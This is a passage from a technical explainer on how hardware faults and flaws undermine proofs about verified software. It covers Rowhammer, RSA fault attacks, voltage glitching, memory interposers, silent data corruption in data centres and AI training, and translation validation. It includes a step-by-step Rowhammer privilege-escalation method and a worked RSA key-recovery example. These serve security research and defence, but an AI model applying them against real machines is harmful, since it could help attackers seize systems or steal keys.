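Sockeye relies on the manual being right. According to the manual for the Raspberry Pi Pico 2, Non-Secure software could change the security level of the DMA engine and so bypass TrustZone. When the team tried this on a real Pico 2, the change had no effect, so the error was in the manual. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because Sockeye will approve an unsafe chip if the manual describes a safe one. Instruction set manuals have errors too, and Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) found some in the x86-64 manual when they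 tested their formal description of 3,155 instruction variants.

The models also omit side channels, and they treat each memory request as complete before the next one starts, so they can miss attacks that depend on overlapping requests. People still have to translate the manuals by hand and assume that the parts they skip don't affect security.

### Flaws that no update can remove

Manufacturers can replace most firmware, but the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, is built into the silicon, so its errors are permanent. In 2018, hackers used a boot ROM error to run Linux on the Nintendo Switch, and another, published in 2019, affects several generations of iPhone. Errors in the circuits are permanent too, although microcode or firmware can sometimes work around them, as with Zenbleed.

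Permanent flaws matter most in a root of trust, a small chip or part of a chip that the rest of the system depends on to start safely. Its boot ROM checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, which checks the one after it, and so on. The root of trust also holds secret keys and uses them to prove to other computers what software is running. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, and OpenTitan is one that ships in Chromebooks.

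MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *MJOLNIR*, use AI agents to look for flaws in processor designs, microcode and firmware, preferably before manufacture. Crashes are a poor guide to these flaws. For example, Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privileges or the memory address supplied, so unprivileged software could read or write memory through DMA. The firmware executed commands it should have rejected, without any memory error of its own. An early prototype of Mjolnir found this flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-7328.

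Harmless code can also look wrong. For example, OpenTitan's firmware stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0, so that a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other. Mjolnir therefore gives its agents a short description of each project's threats, and one agent summarises the project's design for the others. Auditing agents then examine one file each, and a sceptical reviewer rejects weak reports. For each remaining report, another agent writes a test that tries to trigger the flaw in the unmodified code.

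Maintainers confirmed 64 of Mjolnir's findings as previously unknown security bugs. Of these, 37 came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware, so there are fewer than 64 distinct bugs. The other 27 came from one scan each of five more targets: 9 in other Caliptra firmware, 8 in OpenTitan and 10 in OpenPRoT, a related firmware project. Five of the OpenTitan bugs were in the hardware design, at register-transfer level (RTL). Maintainers rejected two of the findings from these five targets.

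To measure what Mjolnir misses, the team ran it on an older version of Caliptra's firmware containing 34 security bugs that developers fixed only after the models' training data ended.

| Type of bug | Bugs | Found with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Found with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerabilities | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Other security fixes | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Extra protections, such as erasing secrets after use | 7 | 0 | 0 |
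| Total | 34 | 10 | 17 |

The best single agents, without Mjolnir's other stages, found 7 and 12 bugs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mjolnir's auditing agents found 18 of the 34 bugs, but its reviewers wrongly dismissed 8 of those 18. In the middle group, the bugs that both models missed mostly involved requirements in outside standards or hardware settings that had to persist through a reset.

The counts also depend on what people consider a bug. When more than one maintainer judged the same finding in Caliptra's main firmware, they agreed only about half the time, mainly because one of them gave less weight to missing protections that an attacker could not exploit directly. Five scans of that firmware with Gemini 3.8 Flash found 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a boot ROM is ready to be made permanent.

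## How do bit flips and deliberate faults invalidate a proof?

Proofs about software assume that memory keeps each value until something writes a new one. Attackers can break this assumption by repeatedly reading the same memory, which flips bits nearby. They can also cause errors by changing a processor's voltage or attaching a device to its memory. One wrong bit can give a program control of the whole machine or reveal a secret key, even if all the software is verified. Some proofs allow for faults, but only within stated limits.

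### How reading one row disturbs the next

Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit in a cell, as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The cells form rows of a few kilobytes each, and the rows form banks. To read any cell, the memory controller must activate its whole row by raising the voltage on a wire along it. This drains the cells' charge into a buffer, which then writes the charge back.

Charge leaks from DRAM cells over time, so the memory controller refreshes every row, typically once every 64 milliseconds. Each activation of a row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. Rowhammer occurs when a program activates one row so often before its neighbours' next refresh that a neighbouring cell loses enough charge to flip its bit.

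In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues produced bit flips in 110 of 129 memory modules (85%) from three major manufacturers, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the most sensitive module, activating a row 139,000 times was enough to flip a bit. This takes about 7 milliseconds, at about 50 nanoseconds per activation, which is well within the time between refreshes.

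The program that does this needs no special privileges. It reads from two addresses in different rows of one bank, removes both from the cache and repeats. Alternating between the two rows forces the controller to close and reopen a row each time. If the program used only one address, the row would stay open in the buffer and no bits would flip.

Denser chips have made the problem worse. Berger and Naseredini, in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, put the number of activations needed on modern chips in the tens of thousands.

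### From one bit to the whole machine

A page table maps each of a program's addresses to a physical page of memory. Only the kernel is supposed to edit it. If an entry points to page 6 (110 in binary) and its lowest bit flips, the entry then points to page 7 (111). If page 7 holds one of the program's own page tables, the program can edit that table and give itself access to any page of memory.

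Seaborn and Dullien (2015) turned this into an attack on Linux:

1. The program hammers its own memory to find cells that flip. The same cells tend to flip every time, so it can pick one in a useful position. In an x86 page-table entry, bit 12 is the lowest bit of the page number, and flipping it leads to another real page. Flipping bit 51, the highest, leads to a page number larger than the machine's memory.
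2. The program returns the page containing that cell to the kernel, then maps one file into its address space thousands of times. The kernel needs more page tables for each copy. They soon fill most of memory, and one of them probably lands on the returned page. Filling 3 GB took about three seconds.
3. The program hammers the neighbouring rows again. An entry that pointed to the file now points to some other page, most likely another of the program's page tables.
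4. By writing to what should be the file, the program edits that page table and maps any physical memory it wants, including the kernel's.

The Register (2015) reported that the attack worked on 15 of the 29 laptops the team tested, in a matter of minutes.

Seaborn and Dullien also broke out of Native Client, a Google sandbox that ran machine code only after a checker had approved it. A bit flip changed the register number in an approved jump instruction, which let the program jump to addresses the checker had ruled out. Proving the checker correct would not have prevented this, because the code changed after the check. Verified checkers for constant-time binaries have the same limit.

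The page-table attack lets a program change memory it has no authority to change, which seL4's integrity theorem rules out. After the flip, every write passes the processor's checks, although the kernel never granted the access. The proof rests on the false assumption that memory changes only when something writes to it, so the corrupted page-table entry cannot occur in its model. This also undermines the other two theorems, because an attacker with access to all of memory can read every secret and rewrite the kernel.

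The seL4 Foundation's *Vulnerability disclosure policy* (2021) says the developers want to hear about wrong hardware assumptions so that they can try to fix them, but warns that some may be impossible to fix. Its example is the assumption that memory is incorruptible, which is "quite fundamental to the proofs" but which Rowhammer may violate. In *Vulnerability report process*, the forum discussion that led to the policy, a developer gives Rowhammer as an example of a problem to document rather than resolve.

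### Error correction and its limit

Servers use error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits with the data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. The simplest code with these properties stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111:

| Bits flipped in 0000 | Memory now holds | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | corrects it to 0000 |
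| 2 | 0011 | reports an error |
| 3 | 0111 | "corrects" it to 1111, which is wrong |

Practical codes need far fewer extra bits but have the same limit. Three flips can leave the data one flip away from a different valid value, so the controller may return that wrong value and report a successful correction.

Attackers have exploited bit flips on three generations of memory, DDR3 to DDR5. On some machines, correcting a flipped bit takes measurably longer than a normal read, so an attacker can find vulnerable bits one at a time without causing a crash, then flip three in the same block at once.

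### In-chip refresh and Phoenix

Since DDR4, memory chips have also contained target row refresh (TRR), which looks for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. TRR can track only a few rows, so the TRRespass attack hammered many at once, and the chip failed to track the ones next to the target. Blacksmith improved on this by activating the rows next to the target more often than the others, which served as decoys. According to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), Blacksmith produced up to 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte on DDR4.

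DDR5 chips have a better version of TRR and their own built-in ECC. In *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026), researchers from ETH Zurich and Google found that the new TRR has far fewer blind spots, spread over many refresh intervals, so an attack has to stay synchronized with thousands of refreshes. The Phoenix attack detects when it has missed a refresh and realigns itself.

Phoenix, which the team disclosed in September 2025, flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, all from SK Hynix. SecurityWeek reports that they gained administrator rights on an ordinary PC with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. According to Notebookcheck, the flips could be used to break SSH logins that use 2,048-bit RSA keys on 73% of the modules, and to alter `sudo`, the Linux program that grants administrator rights, on 33%. The team did not test other manufacturers' chips, which may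 also be vulnerable.

Refreshing memory three times as often stopped the Phoenix attack. But more frequent refreshes leave less time for normal work, and users notice the slowdown. AMD slowed down DDR5 memory in 2026 to guard against Rowhammer. In the Russian news report *Безопасность за чужой счёт* ("security at someone else's expense"), Antipov (2026) objects that there had been no real incidents.

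### Defences that are easier to reason about

TRR's designers keep its workings secret, and nobody can prove much about an undocumented mechanism. Kim and colleagues proposed a simple alternative: each time a row is active, refresh its neighbours with a small probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 for each neighbour, the chance that 139,000 activations pass without refreshing a given neighbour is

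0.999^139,000 ≈ 10^−60.

If a bit in a newer chip flips after only 10,000 activations, the chance of reaching that count without a refresh is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. An attacker can try that many times, so the refresh probability has to rise as chips need fewer activations to flip a bit.

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) is a deterministic defence. The chip counts the activations of every row and alerts the memory controller when a count gets too high, so that the neighbouring rows can be refreshed in time. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes PRAC as an approved standard for upcoming DDR5 and LPDDR6 memory but says current DDR5 systems lack it.

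But PRAC can create a new leak. An alert delays other memory accesses, so one program may be able to learn about another's activity by watching for delays. *When mitigations backfire*, a 2025 paper cited in *Loaded Dice* (2026), describes such timing attacks. A defence that repairs the assumption behind the integrity theorem could therefore add another channel that the confidentiality theorem doesn't cover.

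### Graphics cards

Graphics cards use a different kind of memory, and nobody had shown a Rowhammer attack on it until 2025, when the University of Toronto's GPUHammer flipped bits on an NVIDIA A6000. Flipping a single bit in a neural network's weights could reduce its accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. GPUHammer found only 16 flips per gigabyte, while GDDRHammer, the best of the attacks that followed, found 758. NVIDIA recommended turning on ECC, which stopped all of these attacks.

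Lin and colleagues, from the same university, then found a much stronger pattern. Graphics cards merge repeated reads of the same row, which had kept earlier attacks weak. GPUThor spreads the reads over separate groups of threads so that the card doesn't merge them. It also exploits the fact that these cards' TRR acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals. With ECC off, the team measured how long it took to gain administrator rights with each pattern:

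| NVIDIA card | GPUThor's flips per GB | Time with GPUHammer's pattern | Time with GPUThor's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A6000 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| A5000 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| A4000 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

They then turned on ECC on the A6000. In four banks, they found 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it "corrected" to a wrong value. The triple flip was enough to take over the host computer.

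An attacker could also use many of the detected errors. The card stops all its programs about 10 milliseconds after such an error. In that time, an attacker's program can use a corrupted page-table entry to give itself administrator rights on the host, which takes less than a millisecond. This version of the attack works only if the host's IOMMU, which confines devices to certain regions of memory, is off, as it often is on Ubuntu. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

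GPUThor did not flip any bits on the newer generations of card that the team tested, or on cards with other types of memory.

### How one wrong signature reveals an RSA key

A fault that makes a program output the wrong number may reveal a secret, even if it gives an attacker no access to memory. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton described the classic example, which concerns RSA signatures, in 1997, and Lenstra refined it.

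An RSA key consists of two secret primes, p and q. Their product N is public, and so is a number e. The signature on a message m is the number s for which s^e leaves remainder m when divided by N. A small example is p = 11, q = 17, N = 187, e = 3 and m = 5. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and finding p and q from N is impractical.

To save time, most programs calculate the signature's remainder for each prime separately and then combine the two. Here the remainders are 3 for 11 and 11 for 17, and the only number below 187 with both is 113. Suppose a fault flips the last bit of the first remainder, so that 3 (binary 011) becomes 2 (binary 010):

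| | Remainder for 11 | Remainder for 17 | Signature s | s³ mod 187 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 11 | 113 | 5 |
| Faulty | 2 | 11 | 79 | 107 |

An attacker who sees the faulty signature subtracts the message from its cube and finds the greatest common divisor with N:

gcd(107 − 5, 187) = gcd(102, 187) = 17.

The greatest common divisor, 17, is one of the secret primes, and 187 ÷ 17 gives the other, 11. The method works because the faulty signature is still right for 17 but wrong for 11, so the difference is a multiple of 17 but not of 11. Computers can find greatest common divisors quickly even for huge numbers.

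A proof that the signing program is correct and constant-time does not prevent this, because the proof assumes the bit does not change. A simple defence is to check the signature before releasing it. Here, the program cubes 79, gets 107 instead of 5, and discards the signature.

### Faults through voltage and clock speed

Attackers can cause the same kind of error inside the processor. In each clock cycle, signals have to pass through a circuit and settle before the processor stores the result. A faster clock gives them less time, and a lower voltage slows them down. If they arrive late, the processor stores a wrong value. Attackers once needed physical access to do this, but modern chips let software adjust both settings to save power.

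CLKSCREW, which researchers at Columbia University presented in 2017, used these controls on a Nexus 6 phone. An attacker who controlled the ordinary kernel could cause errors in TrustZone's Secure world, which is supposed to be protected from that kernel. The researchers extracted an encryption key from the Secure world and corrupted a signature check so that it accepted their own code.

Plundervolt, disclosed in December 2019, was a similar attack on Intel's SGX, which creates enclaves, regions of memory that even the kernel can't read. An attacker with administrator rights could briefly lower the processor's voltage while an enclave was signing a message, get a faulty RSA signature, and calculate the key as above. Intel released microcode and firmware updates that lock the voltage setting.

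According to the seL4 Foundation, its proofs assume that the hardware runs within its operating conditions. CLKSCREW and Plundervolt show that software can break this assumption by changing the chip's voltage or clock speed. Designers of a verified system would therefore have to treat permission to change either one as control over everything on the chip. An access policy that treats it as permission to write to one harmless device would satisfy the integrity theorem and still leave the system open to attack.

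### Attacks on the wires to memory

Confidential computing, which includes SGX, is meant to protect cloud customers from the people who run the machines. The processor encrypts a customer's data before sending it to memory and signs a statement of which software is running (attestation). In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on these systems. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and memory.

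| Attack | Memory | Targets | What the interposer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | redirects memory accesses |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | records traffic |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | records traffic |

Battering RAM's interposer cost about $50. It behaves normally while the computer starts and checks its memory, then makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory. An attacker can use this to copy encrypted data and put it back later. The processor decrypts the old data because it does not check whether it is the latest version.

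WireTap and TEE.fail observe memory traffic without altering it, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They work because the processor always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way. If an address holds 5, then 8, then 5 again, the first and third encrypted values are identical. An attacker can get the processor to encrypt known values, build a dictionary of the results, and use it to recognise secret values. With each attack, the researchers recovered attestation keys, which an attacker can use to convince customers that their data are in a protected machine when they are not.

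Intel and AMD responded that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks. That is a clear trust boundary, but customers who want protection from the cloud operator may not expect it, since the operator has physical access.

Processors could prevent Battering RAM's replays by storing a cryptographic check for every piece of data and tracking which version is current. This would also catch Rowhammer flips. Google considers encryption without such integrity checks to be of no real use against Rowhammer.

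### Proofs that allow for faults

Instead of assuming that no faults occur, a proof can include a fault model, which is a precise description of the faults that may occur. A typical theorem then has this form:

If at most k faults of the described kind occur, the program gives the right result or reports an error.

For the four-copy code above, k is 2, and checking every case proves it. With three flips the condition is false, so the theorem guarantees nothing. GPUThor's double flips were within the bound, but the card reported them only after the attacker had used the corrupted data. A useful theorem would also have to guarantee that no program can use the data before the error stops it.

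In *A formal proof of countermeasures against fault injection attacks on CRT-RSA* (2014), Rauzy and Guilley applied this method to two published defences of RSA against the attack that revealed 17. Shamir's defence still allowed many attacks with a single fault. They proved that the defence by Aumüller and colleagues resists any one fault in their model, but it resists two only if the attacker is weaker, for example unable to skip the checks. Checking the signature before release has the same weakness, because a second fault can make the program skip the comparison.

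Some programs can tolerate any number of faults of a restricted kind. *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* (2018) considers one that labels the connected parts of a network, and assumes that Rowhammer can corrupt the high-order bits of the labels as the program writes them. The proof shows that every label is either the one a fault-free run would produce or larger than its position in the list. A correct label is never larger than its position, so the program can recognise the incorrect ones.

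Berger and Naseredini limit where flips can happen instead of how many there are. In their model, each read or write may flip any bits within a certain distance, called the blast radius, with any probabilities. They start from a program like this:

```
x = 1;
while (true) y = y + 1;
```

In an ordinary proof, `x` stays 1 forever. If `x` and `y` are in adjacent rows, however, each access to `y` may corrupt `x`. The theorem, which they checked in Lean, has three conditions:

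- An access can disturb only memory within the blast radius.
- The rows that the program uses are far enough apart that none lies within another's blast radius.
- The program uses no other memory.

The program then behaves exactly as it would without Rowhammer, after any number of steps. If it satisfied noninterference before, it still does. Existing proofs about such a program could therefore remain unchanged.

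The protection uses a lot of memory. In the paper's example, only every third row holds data. The model also covers only the program's own accesses, so accounting for a separate attacker would require adding the attacker's accesses. *ALARM* (2022) instead models the memory's defences as finite-state machines, and simplifies the physics by assuming that a bit always flips once the number of accesses passes a threshold.

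Experiments must determine whether real memory satisfies these models. Manufacturers don't publish which rows are physically adjacent, and chips can rearrange rows internally, so users have to measure the blast radius of each device. A new hammering pattern can make those measurements outdated. For years people assumed that hammering a row affected only its immediate neighbours, until the Half-Double attack flipped bits two rows away.

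## How often do processors silently compute wrong answers?

In large data centres, roughly one processor in a thousand has a defect that sometimes makes it return a wrong result without reporting an error, even when nobody is attacking it. Engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC), and proofs about software assume it never happens.

### Defects, design bugs and radiation

Most of the cases that cloud companies have reported seem to come from manufacturing defects, which are physical flaws in individual chips. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, distinguish these from two other causes of wrong results:

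| Cause | Which chips it affects | Does the error come back? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | individual chips, each in its own way | yes, on the same chip |
| Design bug, such as the Pentium division error | most or all chips of one design | yes, on all of them |
| Radiation, when a particle flips a bit | any chip, at random | no |

A chip with a weak spot can pass every factory test and start to fail weeks or months later. Engineers count these early-life failures as manufacturing defects too.

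Error-correcting memory, which limits Rowhammer, doesn't help here. The processor calculates a wrong value, and the memory then stores that value correctly.

### The first public accounts

In February 2021, Meta described a processor fault on one of its machines. While working out a file's decompressed size, core 59 calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. Errors like this led to missing rows in a database, according to *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021). *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) warns that such a fault can take months to debug.

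Google reported similar faults the same year. Some of its processors gave wrong results for rarely used instructions, which made a large data-analysis program give wrong answers.

Neither Google nor Meta published exact rates. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) quotes Google's estimate of a few bad cores per several thousand machines and Meta's estimate of hundreds of bad processors in hundreds of thousands of machines.

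### Google's figures from 2025

Google estimated in August 2025 that about 5,000 of every million chips turn out to have a manufacturing defect at some point in their lives (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025, *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*). The industry expects 100 to 500 per million. The rate is similar for ordinary processors, graphics processors (GPUs) and AI accelerators.

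Many defective chips crash, which reveals the defect. About 1,000 chips per million can corrupt data silently, though they may also crash. Across 11 of Google's computing platforms, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer generations were not clearly better.

The team also ran many tests on processors from two platforms that it already knew to be bad. The median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, the figures work out as follows:

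100,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 100 bad chips

1,000,000,000 ÷ 820,000 ≈ 1,220 hours between wrong outputs on a typical bad chip

That is about 51 days. If all 100 chips made errors at this rate, the data centre would get a wrong output roughly every 12 hours.

Google also added checks to thousands of AI training jobs, covering 1% of their running time, and found a similar median of 916,000 on defective accelerators. Ordinary programs may therefore not trigger errors much less often than tests do. These rates apply only to chips that Google had already found to be defective. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025), in *Veritas*, noted that nobody had published how often program runs go wrong across a whole fleet.

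The platform figures are lower bounds, because Google can count only the chips its tests expose. Several times, the tests found fewer and fewer bad chips and seemed complete, until further tests found many more. Some platforms may look better only because their tests are less thorough. The newest chips have also had less time to fail.

So many defective chips leave the factory partly because manufacturers can rarely afford to test each one for more than several minutes. Some defects appear only at particular combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed. Even after a chip is found to be defective, the cause is hard to identify. Google sends only the most interesting defective chips, fewer than 10% of the total, back to the manufacturers for detailed analysis. The manufacturers could not reproduce a fault in 36% of those.

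### Alibaba's million processors

Alibaba found a lower rate than Google did. Wang and colleagues tested more than a million of Alibaba's processors over 32 months and found that 361 per million silently corrupted data. Rates ranged from 8 to 929 per million across processor designs. The researchers counted only faults that the manufacturer confirmed, and they knew of some that their tests could not detect, so the difference from Google may be due to the testing as much as to the chips.

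In about half of the 27 faulty processors studied closely, only one core was bad. Some processors failed a particular test hundreds of times a minute, while others failed once in 100 minutes.

Errors often depended on temperature. One processor failed a certain test only above 59 °C, which is within its normal range, and several days of cooler testing found no errors. In another case, errors became rarer after an update made the test software more efficient, so the processor produced less heat.

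Many of the wrong results looked plausible. In double-precision numbers, the standard format for scientific calculation, 99.9% of the errors changed the result by less than 0.02%. But 40% of the errors in 32-bit integers were larger than the correct value itself.

### The same instruction with different results

A defective chip usually makes errors inconsistently, unlike the flawed Pentium, which got the same divisions wrong every time. Vavelidou and colleagues showed this with a tool that makes a program execute each instruction twice and compare the results. They ran it on more than 3,000 servers that Google had quarantined for suspicious behaviour and found 100 defective ones.

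On the servers the researchers studied most closely, both results were wrong, in different ways, in 24% of the mismatches. The same type of instruction could work at more than 99% of the places where it appeared in a program and fail at the rest. Whether it failed depended most on which instructions the processor had executed just before. When the researchers isolated failing instructions from their programs and repeated them for 100 hours with the original inputs, the error recurred on only one server.

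It is hard to tell which part of a faulty chip is broken. In *SEVI*, Mei, Varshini and colleagues (2026) started with more than 2,500 suspect servers and analysed 18 with faulty vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. They blamed the circuit that multiplies vectors. Vavelidou and colleagues consider that conclusion unreliable because the *SEVI* tests checked only vector instructions. In their own study, 31 of the 46 servers that made vector errors also got other kinds of instruction wrong.

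Both findings favour testing with long, varied programs. Meta researchers Deutsch, Dixit and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from their company's fleet, arguing in *PinDrop* for continuous testing with many complex programs.

### Corruption in AI training

Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of GPUs for months. The GPUs constantly combine their results, so one wrong number can spread to all of them.

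Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They found 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs. For a job that uses 10,000 GPUs, this means an incident about every eight days:

35,000,000 ÷ 18 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 194 hours.

Other companies' figures are similar. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Google of one incident every week or two in Google's clusters of AI chips. It also cites Meta's experience with 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed every 2.78 hours and silent corruption caused about 1.4% of the failures, or one incident about every eight days.

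Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. The researchers attribute this to wear from heavy use. Google's team, by contrast, does not expect ageing to cause its early failures, because most occur long before a chip should wear out.

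Engineers easily mistake these faults for software bugs. In one case, defective hardware made the loss, a measure of the model's error, jump in six of ten training runs started from the same saved state. The jumps did not always occur at the same step, whereas a software bug would normally recur at the same point.

Standard tests often miss faulty GPUs. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, a stress test called GPU-Burn detected 20% of the GPUs they had confirmed as faulty, and a set of hardware diagnostics detected 30%. Lei and colleagues put the detection rate of NVIDIA's own diagnostics at about 70%, so the results depend heavily on the tool and on the faults.

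ByteDance now repeats the exact calculation that went wrong. Two halves of the cluster do the same work, and software compares short fingerprints of their results. This detected all the confirmed faulty GPUs, but that count excludes any faults nobody noticed. When the researchers introduced errors on purpose, the method caught 91% of them.

### What a defective chip does to a proof

seL4's proof assumes correct hardware, but manufacturing defects make that assumption false on a small share of chips. On machines with those chips, the program can go wrong repeatedly, and the proof can't be used to identify them. These defects have no effect on the remaining machines, so it would be misleading to call the proof 99.9% reliable on every machine.

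Vavelidou and colleagues found servers that sometimes got comparisons wrong. If a kernel on such a server checks whether an address lies inside the memory that a program may use, a wrong comparison could make it allow a write that its integrity theorem rules out, even though its code is correct.

A proof can still help engineers find the fault. When an ordinary program misbehaves, they usually suspect the code first, but if the code has a proof, they have more reason to suspect the machine. Google uses a weaker form of this reasoning when it looks for bad processors by studying crashes in its operating-system kernels, partly because they are mature and probably have fewer bugs than applications.

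### Comparing the defences

Companies can look for bad chips or check the results of the chips' calculations. The table's figures for screening, testing and crash analysis come from Google and Alibaba, and those for instruction checking come from Vavelidou and colleagues. The figures for duplicate execution and checksums come from *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption*, in which Mu, Bian and colleagues (2026) flipped single bits during calculations on encrypted data.

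| Defence | Cost | What it caught | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening before use | a few days per machine | 12% of defective machines on one Google platform | faults that develop later |
| Testing in service | 0.49% of processor time at Alibaba | a further 29% on the same platform | faults that the tests don't trigger |
| Crash analysis | little or no testing time, until a machine looks suspicious | a further 49% | chips that corrupt data without crashing |
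| Instruction checking | 1.6 to 2.2 times the running time | 39% more defective servers than checks of final results | errors that are identical both times |
| Duplicate execution | about twice the running time | reduced silent errors from about 20% of runs to under 0.1% | errors that are identical both times |
| Checksums | 13–16% more running time | about the same as duplicate execution | errors outside the checked calculation |

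Checks built into applications found the remaining 10% of Google's defective machines.

Alibaba's screening results look very different from Google's, since 90% of the faulty processors Alibaba identified failed a test before use. But Alibaba counted only processors that failed its tests, whereas Google also counted those it found through crashes and application errors. Alibaba also tested at several points before use.

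Testing processors in service trades speed against thoroughness. Meta (2025) describes two tools: Fleetscanner, which tests every machine every 45 to 60 days, and Ripple, which runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. According to The Cyber Post, Ripple found 70% of the corruptions within 15 days. The slower tests took six months to find the same corruptions, but they also found the rest.

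Testing takes less time when it is better targeted. At Alibaba, 560 of the 633 tests found no errors in one large group of processors. Wang and colleagues gave more time to the tests that had found faults before, which cut a round of testing from 10.55 hours to about one hour. They also limited the processors' temperature. On six faulty processors, the total overhead fell from 0.49% of processor time to at most 0.15%.

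Google flags a core in its crash analysis if the core accounts for at least 80% of a machine's kernel crashes. There must be at least five crashes within 30 days, and they must occur in at least three different parts of the kernel, because repeated crashes in one place suggest a software bug. Further tests showed that more than 70% of the flagged cores also corrupted data silently.

Meta's Hardware Sentinel also looks for patterns in crashes and other exceptions, and Meta reports that it outperforms testing by 41%. When Zheng and colleagues tried the method on GPUs, it found only 17.5% of the faulty ones.

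### Checking the results

Finding a bad chip reduces future errors, but the chip may already have produced wrong results. To stop those results from leaving the system, the system has to check its calculations as it runs.

The obvious way to detect these errors is to run every computation twice. Mu and colleagues' results probably make this look better than it would be on a defective chip, because their faults occurred only once and so could not affect both runs. A defective core might make the same mistake both times. Instruction checking has the same weakness, which may be why it missed six servers that checks of the final results caught. Running the second copy on a different core reduces the risk.

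Because defects are permanent, operators can save time by checking only a sample of the work. They will probably catch a bad chip eventually, but some wrong results will go undetected before then. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead repeats the operations on users' data and protects the rest of the program with checksums, which take less computation.

An ordinary checksum is a short number calculated from stored data, which reveals later changes. It doesn't help if the processor calculates a wrong value and then a correct checksum of that value. Checksums for calculations instead work out part of the answer by a second route. For matrices A and B, and a column of ones written **1**,

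(A × B) × **1** = A × (B × **1**).

Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The second route starts with the row sums of B, 11 and 15:

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a faulty core had calculated 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42 and the check would fail. Two errors that cancel within a row would still pass. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the full multiplication takes a billion individual multiplications by the usual method, while the second route takes a million.

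AI training uses low-precision numbers, so the two ways of calculating a result can differ through rounding alone. Lei and colleagues therefore do the sums at higher precision and treat a mismatch only as a warning. Their system then repeats the suspicious calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. These checks, together with comparisons of work that training already does twice, slowed training by only 0.86%.

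Other calculations can be checked with little computation. For example, checking an RSA signature before releasing it prevents faults from exposing the private key, whether a defective core or an attacker causes them. Programmers can also prove that any result that passes such a check is correct. That guarantee holds even if the processor gets the main calculation wrong, as long as the check runs correctly.

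## How far down have proofs been carried?

Even if a check on a result has been proved correct, it still relies on the compiler that translates it and the processor that runs it. Researchers have reduced this reliance by extending proofs downward. seL4's proof reaches the kernel's binary on two architectures, and for a few small devices the proofs run from the application to the circuit description. Proofs about the processors in phones and servers cover only selected parts of those processors.

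### Comparing seL4's binary with its C code

seL4's developers compile the kernel with GCC, which has no proof, and then use translation validation to check what it produced. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, did this in 2013 for 32-bit Arm. One of their examples is a function that averages two unsigned numbers by returning `(i + j) / 2`. GCC turned it into three instructions:

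```
add  r0, r1, r0    ; r0 becomes r1 + r0
lsr  r0, r0, #1    ; shift r0 right by one bit, which halves it
bx   lr            ; return
```

The check has three steps:

1. A decompiler reads the bytes of the binary and looks up each instruction in a formal description of the Arm instruction set architecture (ISA). It combines the effects into one mathematical function, here (r1 + r0) shifted right by one bit. It also produces a proof, in the proof assistant HOL4, that the machine code computes this function.
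2. A second tool takes the mathematical version of the C code that seL4's correctness proof already uses. It turns this into a graph whose nodes are assignments, conditions and function calls, and whose arrows show what happens next. The decompiled function becomes a graph in the same language.
3. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for inputs on which the two graphs give different results. If it shows that none exist, GCC compiled the function correctly.

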